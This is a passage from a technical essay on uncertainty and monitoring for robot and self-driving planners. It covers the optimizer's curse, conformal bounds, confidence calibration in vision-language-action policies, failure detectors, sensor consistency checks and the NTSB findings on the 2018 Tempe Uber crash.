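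The gap widens as the planner compares more plans, from 0.56 *s* for two plans to 2.51 *s* for 100 and 3.24 *s* for 1,000, so a planner that considers more plans reports a lower risk for the same danger. Errors that all the plans share narrow the gap because they don't affect which plan is chosen. If the errors have a correlation of 0.75, the gap for ten plans halves to 0.77 *s*. But the shared error remains in the chosen plan's estimate, and comparing plans can't reveal it.

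*The Optimizer's Curse* (James Smith and Robert Winkler, 2006) analyses this effect in business decisions. Choosing the plan with the lowest estimated risk is still sensible when the plans' true risks differ. Suppose the true risks vary around 5% with a standard deviation of one point. The lowest of ten estimates then averages 2.8%, and the true risk of that plan averages 3.9%. The chosen plan is safer than average, but the planner overstates the improvement by a factor of two.

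Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each estimate towards the average before comparing:

corrected estimate = average + τ² / (τ² + *s*²) × (estimate − average)

In the example the fraction is one half, so 2.8% becomes 3.9%, which is correct. If some plans have noisier estimates than others, the correction pulls those estimates further towards the average, and the planner may choose a different plan. But the developer needs to know τ and *s*, and both may change from one street to the next.

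A risk module can be well calibrated across all the plans a planner evaluates but poorly calibrated for the ones it chooses. Suppose the module reports a 1% risk for each of 1,000 candidate plans. The true risk is zero for 900 of them and 10% for the other 100, which pass close to parked vans. The average true risk is 1%, so the module is calibrated across the full set. If the planner chooses from the second group because those routes are quicker, its chosen plans have ten times the reported risk. A developer therefore has to compare confidence with outcomes for the chosen plans as well.

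### Overestimated values and learned world models

In reinforcement learning, software learns from trial and error which actions earn the most reward. A common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate *Q* of the total future reward for each action in each situation, and updates it towards

reward + γ × (highest *Q* among the next actions)

where γ, slightly below 1, discounts later rewards. Taking the highest of several noisy estimates makes the result too high on average. The inflated value then becomes part of the target for the previous situation, so the error spreads backwards. If the same bias *b* arises at every step and γ is 0.99, the total error can approach 99*b*.

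Hado van Hasselt's *Double Q-learning* (2010) keeps two sets of value estimates, learned from different experience, and uses one to choose an action and the other to value it. If the first set chose an action because it overestimated that action, there is no particular reason for the second to overestimate it too. A planner can similarly re-evaluate its chosen plan with fresh random samples. This removes the overestimate caused by sampling noise, but not errors in the model that generates the samples.

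Prediction errors are a particular problem for planners that use a learned world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each action. The planner searches for actions with good predicted results, and some of the most favorable predictions will be wrong. In *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a game-playing agent entirely inside a learned copy of a game in which monsters shoot fireballs. The agent found a way of moving that stopped the copy's monsters from shooting. With the copy at its least random setting, the agent survived an average of 2,086 time steps in the copy but only 193 in the real game, about as long as an agent that moved at random.

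Ha and Schmidhuber then made the predictions of the copy of the game more random, which made its mistakes harder for the agent to exploit. At the best level of randomness, the agent survived for 918 steps in the copy and 1,092 in the real game. Another common approach is to train several world models and avoid plans for which their predictions disagree.

### When the plan changes what others do

A forecast calibrated on recorded drives describes how people behaved around the vehicles that made the recordings. Suppose the logs contain 1,000 lane changes in front of another car, and the other driver made room in 950 of them. A forecaster trained on these logs predicts a 95% chance that the other driver will make room, and it is calibrated on similar data. But human drivers often wait for a sign, such as the other car slowing down, before they move over. Suppose a robot makes half of its attempts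 without such a sign. If drivers make room in 40% of those attempts and 95% of the rest, the robot's overall success rate is 67.5%.

Other people also react to the vehicle. A driver edging out of a driveway, as in the Zoox crash in Las Vegas, may stop because she sees the robotaxi coming. If the robotaxi brakes to let her out, she may go after all. A better forecaster would predict her behaviour separately for each plan the robotaxi could follow, but the logs contain few examples of plans that human drivers rarely choose.

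New data can correct some of this. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) showed that repeated retraining settles on a model that suits the behaviour it causes, provided that people's behaviour doesn't change too sharply with the predictions. That model may still be poor for driving. For example, a robot that never tries to merge because it predicts that nobody will make room will never collect data that could contradict that prediction.

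### Conformal bounds on other people's paths

A planner can replace its forecaster's confidence with error bounds from conformal prediction, the counting procedure described earlier. Lars Lindemann and colleagues did this in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (2023). They use recorded trajectories to calculate a separate error radius for each number of steps ahead. The planner then draws a circle of that radius around each predicted position and accepts only plans that stay outside the circles.

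To make all the circles hold at once, they divide the permitted failure probability among the steps. With a total of 5% and 20 steps, each step gets 0.25%, and a finite radius then requires at least 399 calibration trajectories. The division allows for the worst case, in which the steps never fail together, so the circles are usually wider than necessary.

These bounds also avoid the selection effect because they apply to the pedestrian's path. If they hold, they hold for every plan the planner might choose. Lindemann and colleagues proved that the vehicle stays safe with the chosen probability as long as the planner can always find a plan outside the circles. They demonstrated the method in the driving simulator CARLA at an intersection full of pedestrians.

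The proof assumes that the vehicle's actions do not change the distribution of the pedestrians' paths. This may be nearly true for a car that keeps well away from everyone, but it fails for a car that has to negotiate its way through a crowd, because calibration on recorded paths gives no guarantee for the paths people take in response to the car. The circles may also cover the whole street, leaving no permitted plan, so the planner needs a fallback such as stopping.

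A bound calibrated on individual candidate actions may hold less often for the action a planner selects. *SentryVLA* (Lyu, Chen and Beksi, 2026) adds such a bound to a vision-language-action model, a robot policy that turns images and instructions directly into movements. The policy proposes ten movements, and a small network predicts an upper limit on how far each one is from what a human demonstrator would do. The robot executes the movement with the lowest limit. Conformal calibration makes the limit hold for 90% of individual candidates.

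The 90% figure applies to a single sampled candidate, but the robot executes whichever of ten candidates has the most favourable prediction. If each limit can fail 10% of the time, in the worst case one of the ten could fail every time the robot plans, and the planner could always pick that candidate. A developer could obtain a limit for the executed movement by selecting candidates the same way in the calibration data and measuring only the errors of those selected.

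Ranking the ten candidates by predicted distance still helped the robot choose a better movement, even though the guarantee does not cover the movement it chose. In 300 simulated trials, the ranking raised the policy's success rate from 56% to 73%. Picking a candidate at random gave 57%, and averaging all ten gave 66%.

### Asking a person for help

A robot can also ask for help when several plans seem plausible. *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023), by Ren, Dixit and colleagues, introduced KnowNo, a method for robots whose planner is a large language model. If someone asks the robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there is a plastic bowl and a metal one, the language model writes a short list of possible next steps and gives each a probability.

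Conformal prediction determines which options stay on the list. The developer collects scenarios with known correct answers and, for each one, records one minus the probability the model assigned to the correct option. With 99 scenarios and a target of 85%, the cut-off is the 85th smallest of these values. If the cut-off is 0.7, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.3. If only one option remains, the robot carries it out. If "plastic bowl" has a probability of 0.48 and "metal bowl" has 0.45, both remain, and the robot asks for help.

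On average, the correct option stays on the list in at least 85% of new scenarios drawn from the same distribution as the calibration scenarios. For tasks with several steps, KnowNo calibrates on the lowest probability the model assigns to the correct option at any step, so the guarantee covers the whole task. Ren and colleagues tested it in simulation and on real robots that rearranged objects on tables and in a kitchen. It met the chosen success targets and needed less human help than the alternatives they tested.

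KnowNo's guarantee covers the choice of plan. It assumes that the person answers correctly, that the text given to the language model correctly describes the objects in the scene, and that the robot can carry out each step. If the robot misidentifies the metal bowl as plastic from its camera image, it may not detect any ambiguity and never ask for help. If the robot chooses the right bowl but drops it, the guarantee doesn't count the drop as an error.

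### Action probabilities as confidence

With a vision-language-action model there may be no written plan to check, because one network produces the movements directly. Zollo and Zemel tested whether the network's own probabilities could indicate if the robot would complete its task. OpenVLA, for example, divides each of seven parts of a movement, such as the hand's rotation and the gripper's opening, into numbered steps. It gives each step a probability and chooses the most probable one. The confidence score is the average of the seven highest probabilities:

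confidence = (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*₇) / 7

If the seven values are 0.99, 0.95, 0.9, 0.9, 0.85, 0.8 and 0.7, the score is 0.87. Zollo and Zemel compared this score, taken before the robot's first movement, with the result of the whole attempt. They tested four models on four groups of simulated household tasks from the LIBERO benchmark, with 500 attempts per group. The table shows the calibration error (ECE) in percentage points, with the success rate in brackets.

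| Model | Spatial | Object | Goal | LIBERO-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 8.8 (83%) | 6.0 (88%) | 15.1 (76%) | 38.1 (53%) |
| MolmoAct | 11.3 (86%) | 4.6 (94%) | 12.9 (85%) | 17.5 (77%) |
| UniVLA | 16.2 (97%) | 8.2 (96%) | 11.6 (96%) | 13.4 (93%) |
| NORA | 9.9 (89%) | 21.0 (96%) | 6.5 (88%) | 18.4 (67%) |

OpenVLA did worst on LIBERO-10, which has longer tasks, with a calibration error of 38 points and a success rate of 53%. If its confidence scores were too high throughout, they averaged about 91%. Zollo and Zemel ran compressed versions of OpenVLA on the other three groups of tasks and found errors of 6 to 16 points.

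For OpenVLA and MolmoAct, the error was generally lower on groups with a higher success rate. UniVLA and NORA showed no such clear pattern. Zollo and Zemel suggest this is because these two models encode movements in a compressed form, so their probabilities are less directly connected to the movement.

Some of the error is underconfidence. UniVLA completed 97.2% of the Spatial tasks, so overconfidence can account for at most 2.8 of its 16.2 points of error. The error also depends on how the probabilities are combined. For UniVLA, using the highest probability instead of the average reduced the error across the four groups from 12.3 points to 4.9. Using the lowest reduced it from 11.6 to 8.3 for MolmoAct but raised it from 14.0 to 44.2 for NORA.

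Zollo and Zemel also replaced every confidence score with the average for that model and task group. This barely changed the Brier score in most cases. The individual confidence scores therefore seem to add little information about which attempts will fail, at least before the robot moves.

### Confidence during a task

Confidence became more informative once the robot had started a task. Zollo and Zemel tracked OpenVLA and its 8-bit version through three groups of tasks. Calibration error fell sharply until about halfway through an attempt, then levelled off or rose back towards its original level. The difference in average confidence between successful and failed attempts also tended to be greatest around halfway.

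The scores became less reliable late in an attempt, because a robot that has already knocked over a bottle can still give its next movement a high probability. Averaging all scores since the start of the attempt separated failures from successes better, but the averages for failed attempts were still far too high.

These results use the percentage of the attempt completed, which is known only afterwards, so a working robot would have to estimate it. As a demonstration, Zollo and Zemel examined attempts to put a wine bottle on a rack. Their rule would stop the robot if its confidence fell into the lowest 10% for that stage and its hand was close to an object. The rule would have stopped the robot before it knocked the bottle over in one attempt, but would also have interrupted a grasp that led to success in another.

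### Rephrased instructions and separate corrections

A robot should be about equally confident whether the instruction is "pick up the black bowl" or "lift the black bowl". Zollo and Zemel had a language model write 20 versions of each instruction and averaged the policy's confidence over them, but the robot still acted on the original wording.

For OpenVLA, this cut the calibration error from 8.8 points to 5.3 on Spatial tasks, from 6.0 to 3.6 on Object tasks and from 15.1 to 11.6 on Goal tasks. The error changed little for the other models, which were tested only on Spatial tasks. NORA's fell from 9.9 to 9.2 and UniVLA's from 16.2 to 15.7, while MolmoAct's rose from 11.3 to 11.4.

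Confidence averaged across rephrased instructions partly reflects movements that the robot doesn't make. On Spatial tasks, OpenVLA produced exactly the same first arm movement after a rephrasing only 13% of the time, although most differences were small and the gripper command almost always matched. The average can still help if wording affects confidence more than it affects the chance of success.

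Calibration error is also up to twice as large for some parts of a movement as for others. Zollo and Zemel therefore fitted a separate Platt correction for each part before averaging the scores, which doesn't change the robot's movements. They fitted the corrections on 100 of the 500 attempts and tested them on the other 400, repeating this with 1,000 random splits. Separate corrections consistently gave a lower calibration error than a single correction to the combined score, by almost 20% in some cases.

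All these experiments ran in simulation, with models trained further on the same kinds of tasks. Real robots have noisy sensors, delays and worn parts, so Zollo and Zemel don't claim the policies are trustworthy outside the simulator.

### Ranking failures

Much of the later research is about whether a score can separate attempts that will fail from those that will succeed. The usual measure is AUROC, which is the probability that a random failure gets a higher risk score than a random success. Guessing gives 0.5. A detector that assigns a risk of 2% to every failure and 1% to every success has a perfect AUROC of 1, but its scores can't be used as probabilities, because every attempt it rated at 2% failed.

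SAFE (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) trains a small network on the policy's internal features from successful and failed attempts to output a failure score at each step. Conformal calibration on successful attempts then sets an alarm threshold that varies over time and limits false alarms. FAIL-Detect (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) trains only on successful attempts and flags behavior that departs from them. This means no one has to make a robot fail on purpose, but an unusual success may also cause an alarm.

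Lyu and colleagues compared both with their own monitor, which measures the Mahalanobis distance between the policy's internal features and those from successful demonstrations. They ran the policy π₀ 500 times on each group of LIBERO tasks. The table shows the AUROC on tasks held out from the detectors' training.

| Detector | Object | Spatial | Goal | LIBERO-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE, one step at a time | 0.929 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.683 |
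| SAFE, with memory of earlier steps | 0.794 | 0.560 | 0.572 | 0.677 |
| FAIL-Detect | 0.904 | 0.549 | 0.497 | 0.473 |
| Distance from demonstrations | 0.965 | 0.581 | 0.599 | 0.709 |

All the detectors worked well on Object tasks, but none did much better than guessing on Spatial tasks, so a detector's performance on one task group is a poor guide to its performance on another. The distance monitor performed best on three of the four groups, though its developers ran the comparison.

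Another experiment tested the monitor on a real robot arm near the edge of its reach. Without the monitor, the arm triggered a protective stop in all 20 trials. The monitor halted 16 of its 20 trials early, and the arm triggered a protective stop in the other four. Because every trial led towards a failure, the experiment doesn't measure how often the monitor would interrupt an attempt that would have succeeded.

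An AUROC can also be inflated if some tasks are much harder than others, because a detector can score well by recognising the task. Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, found that the usual evaluations on LIBERO-10 mainly reward this ability and only weakly test whether a score distinguishes risky starts from safe ones within the same task. Lyu and colleagues calculated the AUROC within each task and then averaged the results, so recognising the task did not help the detectors in the table.

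### Training a policy to be less confident when it fails

Godwin (2026), in *CalVLA*, changed the policy's own probabilities. He paired moments from successful and failed attempts at the same task, taken after a similar share of the attempt had passed. Further training then adjusted OpenVLA to reduce

(max(0, 0.2 − confidence in the success + confidence in the failure))²

This penalty is zero when the confidence in the successful attempt exceeds the confidence in the other by at least 0.2. If the successful attempt scores 0.85 and the other scores 0.80, the penalty is 0.15², or 0.0225. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so it trains them to rank attempts but does not make a score of 0.8 mean an 80% chance of success.

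On 100 held-out LIBERO-10 attempts, the original policy's confidence had an AUROC of 0.45, slightly worse than guessing. After the extra training, the AUROC averaged 0.74 across three random seeds. Godwin also trained a linear readout, a weighted sum of the original policy's internal features, to predict failure, and it reached 0.64. The 95% interval for the difference between the extra training and the readout runs from −0.01 to 0.20, so it is unclear which is better.

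The validation results add to the doubt. On the 50 attempts that Godwin used to choose between settings, the linear readout scored 0.70 and the retrained policy 0.63, but the retrained policy scored higher in the final test.

The retrained policy also completed fewer tasks on average. The original succeeded in 58 of the 100 test attempts, and the three retrained versions in 58, 54 and 53. The average drop of three points could be chance, but the training could plausibly have caused it. The policy chooses its movements using the same probabilities that the training changes, so changing its confidence can also change its movements. The early movements in a failed attempt may have been correct, and the training may have made the policy less likely to repeat them. A separate readout avoids this risk because it leaves the policy unchanged.

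### Failure detection under changed conditions

How well a detector identifies failures can vary greatly with the test conditions. In *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Lee and Har (2026) make four copies of a policy, add small random changes to each copy's weights, and measure how much the copies and the original disagree about the next movements. When they moved objects, this method detected failures with an AUROC of 0.96 in Spatial tasks but only 0.64 in Object tasks. The policy also failed more often in the Object tasks, completing only 21% of attempts, so the detector was less reliable where failures were more common.

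*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) prepares SAFE for changed conditions by running the policy again with distracting objects and reworded instructions, then using the new attempts for both training and calibration. This improved failure detection in simulation and on a real robot arm. It doesn't restore the conformal guarantee, because the robot may encounter changes unlike those in the added data.

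The size of the improvement is hard to judge. Rajaprakash and colleagues report F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures detected. On the real robot with the policy π₀, F1 rose from 0.41 with SAFE to 0.54 with SAFECAST, but a detector that always predicted failure would have scored 0.73. With another policy, π₀-FAST, SAFECAST scored 0.81, compared with 0.77 for constant alarms. They also report an area under the curve, but their calculation gives constant alarms a score of 0 instead of the usual 0.5, so it isn't comparable with the AUROC values above.

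False-alarm limits also become less reliable on new tasks. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, calibrated a failure detector in 14 runs. With a standard conformal threshold, the false-alarm rate stayed within its target in 57% to 71% of runs on familiar tasks, but in at most 21% on unfamiliar ones. The theory allows for the misses on familiar tasks, since any one calibration set can miss the target, while the drop on unfamiliar tasks reflects the changed conditions.

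The proposed method looks for a threshold that limits false alarms and catches a minimum share of failures before they happen. It returns no threshold if the calibration data don't support both targets with 90% confidence, which happened in 4 to 7 of the 14 runs, depending on the target. In the remaining runs, both targets were always met on familiar tasks. On unfamiliar tasks, the false-alarm limit held in 40% to 86% of those runs. The comparison with the standard method is therefore uneven, because the standard method also had to produce a threshold in the difficult runs.

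An alarm also has to come early enough to be useful. Podolinsky and colleagues measured the share of failures detected in time, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0% to 40%. Alarms unrelated to failure would score about 20%. On a real robot, the version of SAFE with memory scored 44.5% on familiar tasks and 25.1% on unfamiliar ones. Their own detector scored 47.6% and 25.8%, so neither gave much useful warning on unfamiliar tasks.

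### Turning a failure score into a probability

A developer can convert a ranking score into a probability by comparing it with the outcomes of past attempts. *VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) does this for policies that produce continuous movements and so have no action probabilities to average. To measure how familiar each moment of an attempt is, the method first labels every moment in the successful demonstrations with a random list of +1s and −1s, then trains a small network to predict the labels from the policy's internal features.

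The network can learn a situation's random label exactly if the situation occurs only once. If similar situations occur 100 times with different random labels, the best prediction is the average of those labels, which is close to zero. The average squared prediction is 1/*n* for a situation that occurs *n* times, so a small output means the situation is familiar. VLAConf combines these values over the attempt so far, then converts the result into a probability of success using Platt scaling fitted on labelled successes and failures.

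The method assumes that the robot is more likely to succeed in situations that resemble its demonstrations. This is reasonable for a policy that learned by imitation, but the robot may still handle an unfamiliar cup well or drop a familiar one. The final scaling can't separate a success from a failure if both have the same familiarity score.

*Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues, 2026) treats the probability of success at each step of an attempt as a value to learn with temporal-difference learning, a technique from reinforcement learning. If a robot has a 60% chance of success now, its average chance one step later must also be 60%. For example, it might rise to 90% after a good grasp and fall to 30% after a poor one, if the two are equally likely. Temporal-difference learning applies this rule by moving each estimate towards the next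 one, and the last towards 1 for success or 0 for failure. Q-learning inflates its estimates by taking the highest of several values, but this method avoids that step when it estimates success only for the movements the policy actually makes.

An alarm has a probability attached to it as well, which depends on how often the robot fails. Podolinsky and colleagues calculate it with Bayes' rule:

*P*(failure | alarm) = π*d* / (π*d* + (1 − π)*f*)

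Here π is the share of attempts that fail, *d* the share of failures that trigger an alarm and *f* the share of successes that do. Suppose a detector catches 70% of failures and raises a false alarm in 10% of successes. If the robot fails in 10% of attempts, an alarm means a 44% chance of failure. If a new kitchen raises the failure rate to 30%, an alarm means a 75% chance of failure, even though *d* and *f* are unchanged.

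## Which errors can consistency checks detect?

A consistency check compares a vehicle's outputs with each other, with earlier outputs, with a map or with physical limits. A moving vehicle can run such checks without access to ground truth, such as a pedestrian's true position. A check detects an error only if the error causes a disagreement in one of these comparisons, so even a large error is undetectable if it passes every available check.

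### What the residual contains

Suppose three sensors measure the distance to a parked car 40 m away. The usual way to combine their readings is least squares, which chooses the distance with the smallest total squared difference from the readings. If the sensors are equally accurate, this estimate is the average of the readings. Each reading's residual is the reading minus the estimate.

| Readings (m) | Estimate (m) | Residuals (m) | Error of the estimate (m) |
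|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 40, 46 | 42 | −2, −2, 4 | 2 |
| 46, 46, 46 | 46 | 0, 0, 0 | 6 |
| 46, 46, 40 | 44 | 2, 2, −4 | 4 |

Three sensors measure a distance of 40 m, and software averages their readings. If one sensor reads 6 m too far, the residuals show an error, and the faulty sensor has the largest one. If all three read 6 m too far, they agree perfectly, so the check detects nothing even though the estimate is worse. If two read 6 m too far, the check raises an alarm, but the correct sensor has the largest residual. Software that discards the outlier would then change the estimate from 44 m to 46 m, which is further from the true distance.

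The same thing happens whenever the readings depend linearly on the unknown quantities:

*z* = *Hx* + *f* + noise

Here *z* is the list of readings, *x* is the true state, and *f* is the fault. The matrix *H* converts a state into the readings that perfect sensors would give. In the example, *x* is the distance and *H* is a column of three ones. The least-squares estimate is

*x̂* = (*H*ᵀ*H*)⁻¹*H*ᵀ*z*

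and the residual is

*r* = *z* − *Hx̂* = (*I* − *H*(*H*ᵀ*H*)⁻¹*H*ᵀ)(*f* + noise)

where *I* is the identity matrix. The matrix in front of (*f* + noise) removes anything of the form *Hd*, which is anything that a change *d* in the true state could have produced. If the fault is *f* = *Hd*, the readings become *H*(*x* + *d*) + noise, exactly what healthy sensors would give in the state *x* + *d*. The estimate shifts by *d* and the residual doesn't change. A cleverer calculation on the same readings can't help, because the two situations produce the same data. (Noise leaves some residual even without a fault, so a monitor raises an alarm only above a threshold.)

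Most faults are partly hidden. The fault (0, 0, 6) is the sum of a hidden part (2, 2, 2), which shifts the estimate, and a visible part (−2, −2, 4), which is the residual. The squared sizes are 12 and 24, so two thirds of the total is visible. For the fault (6, 6, 0), the squared sizes are 48 and 24, so only one third is visible. *S2S-FDD* (2026), a paper on fault diagnosis in industrial equipment, gives the general formula for the case without noise:

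‖*r*‖² = ‖*f*‖² sin²θ

θ is the angle between the fault and the set of readings that some state could produce. If all three sensors share the same error, θ is zero. The paper's theorem also includes a lower bound on the residual that stays above zero for any fault, which can't be right when θ is zero.

Estimating a camera's position from known landmarks has the same weakness. *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (2026) explains that faults of the form *Hd* are the hardest to detect and shift the estimate the most. An image of *n* landmarks provides 2*n* coordinates, so if the camera has *m* unknowns, a residual can appear in only 2*n* − *m* independent directions. With four runway corners and six unknowns (three for position and three for orientation), faults are detectable in two directions and hidden in the other six. The paper adds that no finite bound on the position error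 is possible without assumptions about which faults can occur.

More sensors help if their errors differ. *On Redundant Observability* (2018) gives conditions for detecting faults in up to *q* of *p* sensors from the residual. Roughly, any *p* − *q* of the sensors must be enough to determine the state. Any one of the three distance sensors is enough to determine the distance, so faults in one or two of them leave a residual, but faults in all three may not. Identifying the faulty sensor is harder and works reliably only if no more than one of the three is faulty.

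The same argument applies to a learned detector, although it has no simple matrix *H*. A check on the modules' outputs can't detect an error if correct modules would have given the same outputs for some other possible scene.

### Checks over time

Real pedestrians don't vanish for a single frame or turn into bicycles, so software can check each output against earlier ones. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) describes a rule of this kind. If a detector classifies an object as a cyclist with probability above 0.7, it should still do so with probability above 0.6 in each of the next five frames.

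Such checks can find errors that confidence scores miss. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (2020) applied several of them to a video detector, including one for objects that flicker in and out. For each check, the researchers looked at the ten errors with the highest confidence. Some were at about the 94th percentile of all the detector's boxes, so a monitor that looks only for low confidence would have let them through. (A missing box has no score, so for flicker they used the average score of the surrounding boxes.)

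An error that stays the same from frame to frame passes these checks. For example, the life-size figure on the back of a bus, mentioned earlier, would have a steady track.

Checks over time also have to estimate where an object started and how fast it was moving, and those estimates can absorb a fault. *Sparse Fault Detection in Linear Systems* (2026) calculates how much of each fault the unknown starting state hides. Suppose a tracker measures a car's position ten times and assumes that its speed is constant, but the speed changes once, by 1 m per reading. If the change comes after the sixth reading, the best straight line through all ten positions absorbs 83% of the squared deviation this causes. If the change comes after the second reading, the line absorbs 99.7%, because the last nine positions lie on a straight line and the track looks like that of a car that always had the new speed.

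Errors in unmeasured quantities can remain hidden indefinitely. Suppose a tracker measures only positions, ten times per second. Its speed estimate is 2 m/s too high, but its motion model moves every object 0.2 m too little per frame. The two errors cancel, so every predicted position matches the next measurement, but the planner still receives the wrong speed. *Analysis increments for model bias diagnosis and correction* (2026), a paper on forecast models corrected by observations, proves that in linear models no method using only the observations can detect this kind of bias.

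### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle from Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what the software had recorded. The table is based on its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

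| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (LiDAR, as in all later rows) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane to the left |
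| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the vehicle's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the vehicle's lane |

Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path, so it repeatedly predicted that a woman walking across the road would stay where she was. It never classified her as a pedestrian. The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second. Uber had designed in this delay because it was concerned about false alarms. The vehicle was travelling at 39 mph just before it hit her.

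The software reported no sensor or system failures during the trip, although the disagreement was visible in its outputs. A monitor that raised an alarm at the third change of class would have done so at least 2.7 seconds before impact, when the vehicle was still about 50 m away. If the vehicle had started braking immediately, it could have stopped in about 42 m within the software's normal braking limits.

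This calculation relies on hindsight. The NTSB doesn't report how often the software reclassified harmless objects, so it is unclear whether the rule would have caused constant false alarms. A steady classification wouldn't have guaranteed a correct forecast either. Whenever the label "vehicle" or "bicycle" lasted long enough, the software wrongly predicted that she would travel along the next lane.

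After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's history when the object's class changes and to account for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks. In Uber's simulation, a later version classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. Because Uber had made several changes, the simulation doesn't show how much keeping the history helped. The NTSB named the probable cause as the safety operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, and listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors.

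### Checks across sensors

A vehicle with several sensors can also compare what they detect at the same moment. *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues, 2024) describes a monitor that requires at least two kinds of sensor to detect every object in a safety zone around the vehicle. The monitor calculates the zone from the vehicle's speed, steering angle and size. It ignores objects outside the zone and checks whether the camera and LiDAR lists of the remaining objects agree within set tolerances. If the LiDAR detects a pedestrian in the zone and the camera does not, the check fails.

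A consistency check between two sensors passes if both miss a pedestrian, because their empty detection lists agree. It also passes if they make the same mistake about an object's class or position. Antonante and colleagues give the example of two classifiers that learned from similar data and assign the same wrong label. How often such shared errors occur depends on what the sensors and models have in common.

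The tolerances can't be too strict, since cameras and LiDARs measure at different times. If an object approaches at 20 m/s and the measurements are 50 milliseconds apart, the two distances differ by 1 m even if both are correct. Aslam and colleagues tested their monitor with a model car in a laboratory and described the results qualitatively, so their experiments don't provide an error rate for real traffic.

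### Maps, physical limits and rules about the scene

A map lets the vehicle compare its detections with what should be there. Uber's test vehicles, for example, confirmed their position by continually matching kerbs, signs and buildings to a stored map. Such a check can show that the estimated position is one lane off, or that the camera has missed a stop sign. It is of little use for checking detections of pedestrians and other cars, which aren't on the map.

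Some position errors cause no mismatch between a vehicle's detections and its map. If identical lamp posts stand in a row 30 m apart, a vehicle whose estimated position is off by 30 m along the row may still detect a post at every mapped location. The map can also contain the sensor's errors. Uber made its maps by driving the routes with the same sensor systems that its test vehicles used. If the LiDARs on the mapping vehicle and the test vehicle both place everything 20 cm too far to the left, the detections match the map, and the test vehicle drives 20 cm left of the lane's centre.

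Checks against physical limits reject impossible movements but can miss slow drift. Antonante and colleagues describe a test of whether the vehicle's estimated movement between two LiDAR scans is possible given its dynamics. If the estimate jumps 5 m between scans a tenth of a second apart, it implies a speed of 50 m/s and fails the test in city traffic. If the estimate drifts by 2 cm per scan, the speed error is only 0.2 m/s, which is easily within the limits, so the estimate passes even though the position is 2 m off after ten seconds.

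Software can also apply logical rules about the scene. A rule that pedestrians must stand on the ground would reject a figure printed on the side of a bus, a metre above the road. It would accept the same figure on a poster that reaches down to the pavement.

Rules like this are only as reliable as the assumptions behind them. Uber's software didn't account for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks. If a monitor had enforced the same assumption, a correct classification of the woman in Tempe as a pedestrian would have failed the check.

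### From failed checks to faulty modules

If the camera and LiDAR disagree, at least one of them is probably wrong, but that check alone can't show which. Antonante and colleagues developed a method that identifies the faults by combining the results of many checks. It represents a perception system as a diagnostic graph, which links each check to the failures it could reveal. For example, a check that compares the object lists from the camera and LiDAR is linked to "camera missed an object" and "LiDAR missed an object".

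The graph can also include known relationships, such as the rule that a module counts as faulty if its output is wrong. Tests can span several moments, for instance to check that an obstacle doesn't disappear while still in view. The developer must list the possible failures in advance, although the list can include an entry for an unknown failure.

The meaning of a test result depends on how the test behaves when both outputs it compares are wrong. Antonante and colleagues consider three models of this behavior.

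| Model of the test | Neither output wrong | One wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Weak-OR | Pass | Fail | Pass or fail |
| Weaker-OR | Pass | Pass or fail | Pass or fail |

The OR model rules out two modules making the same mistake and agreeing, while Weak-OR allows it. Weaker-OR also allows the test to miss a fault when only one output is wrong, which could happen if the tolerance is too loose.

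A diagnostic graph is κ-diagnosable if the test results always identify the faults correctly when there are at most κ of them. This requires that two different sets of up to κ faults never produce the same results. The idea comes from research, begun in the late 1960s, on groups of processors that check each other. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (2020), an earlier paper on the same method, explains that this research faced the same difficulty, because several faulty processors can give wrong results that agree.

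Software can compare the three distance sensors in pairs under the Weak-OR model. If only sensor C is faulty, the comparison of A and B passes and the other two fail. The results are the same if A and B are instead faulty in the same way. The software can therefore correctly identify a single faulty sensor only if it can assume that there aren't two.

Antonante and colleagues give general conditions for tests that compare two items under Weak-OR. With *N* possible failures, κ can't exceed either (*N* − 1)/2 or the number of tests that cover the least-tested failure. The tests must also connect enough different failures. For the three sensors, the first limit is one fault and the second is at least one.

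They applied the analysis to Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, which detects obstacles using a camera, a LiDAR, a radar and a module that combines their results. The diagnostic graph is 5-diagnosable under the OR model, 3-diagnosable under Weak-OR and 0-diagnosable under Weaker-OR. The software and tests are the same in all three cases, so the guarantee differs only because of what the developer assumes about how the tests behave when modules fail.

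### Finding the most likely faults

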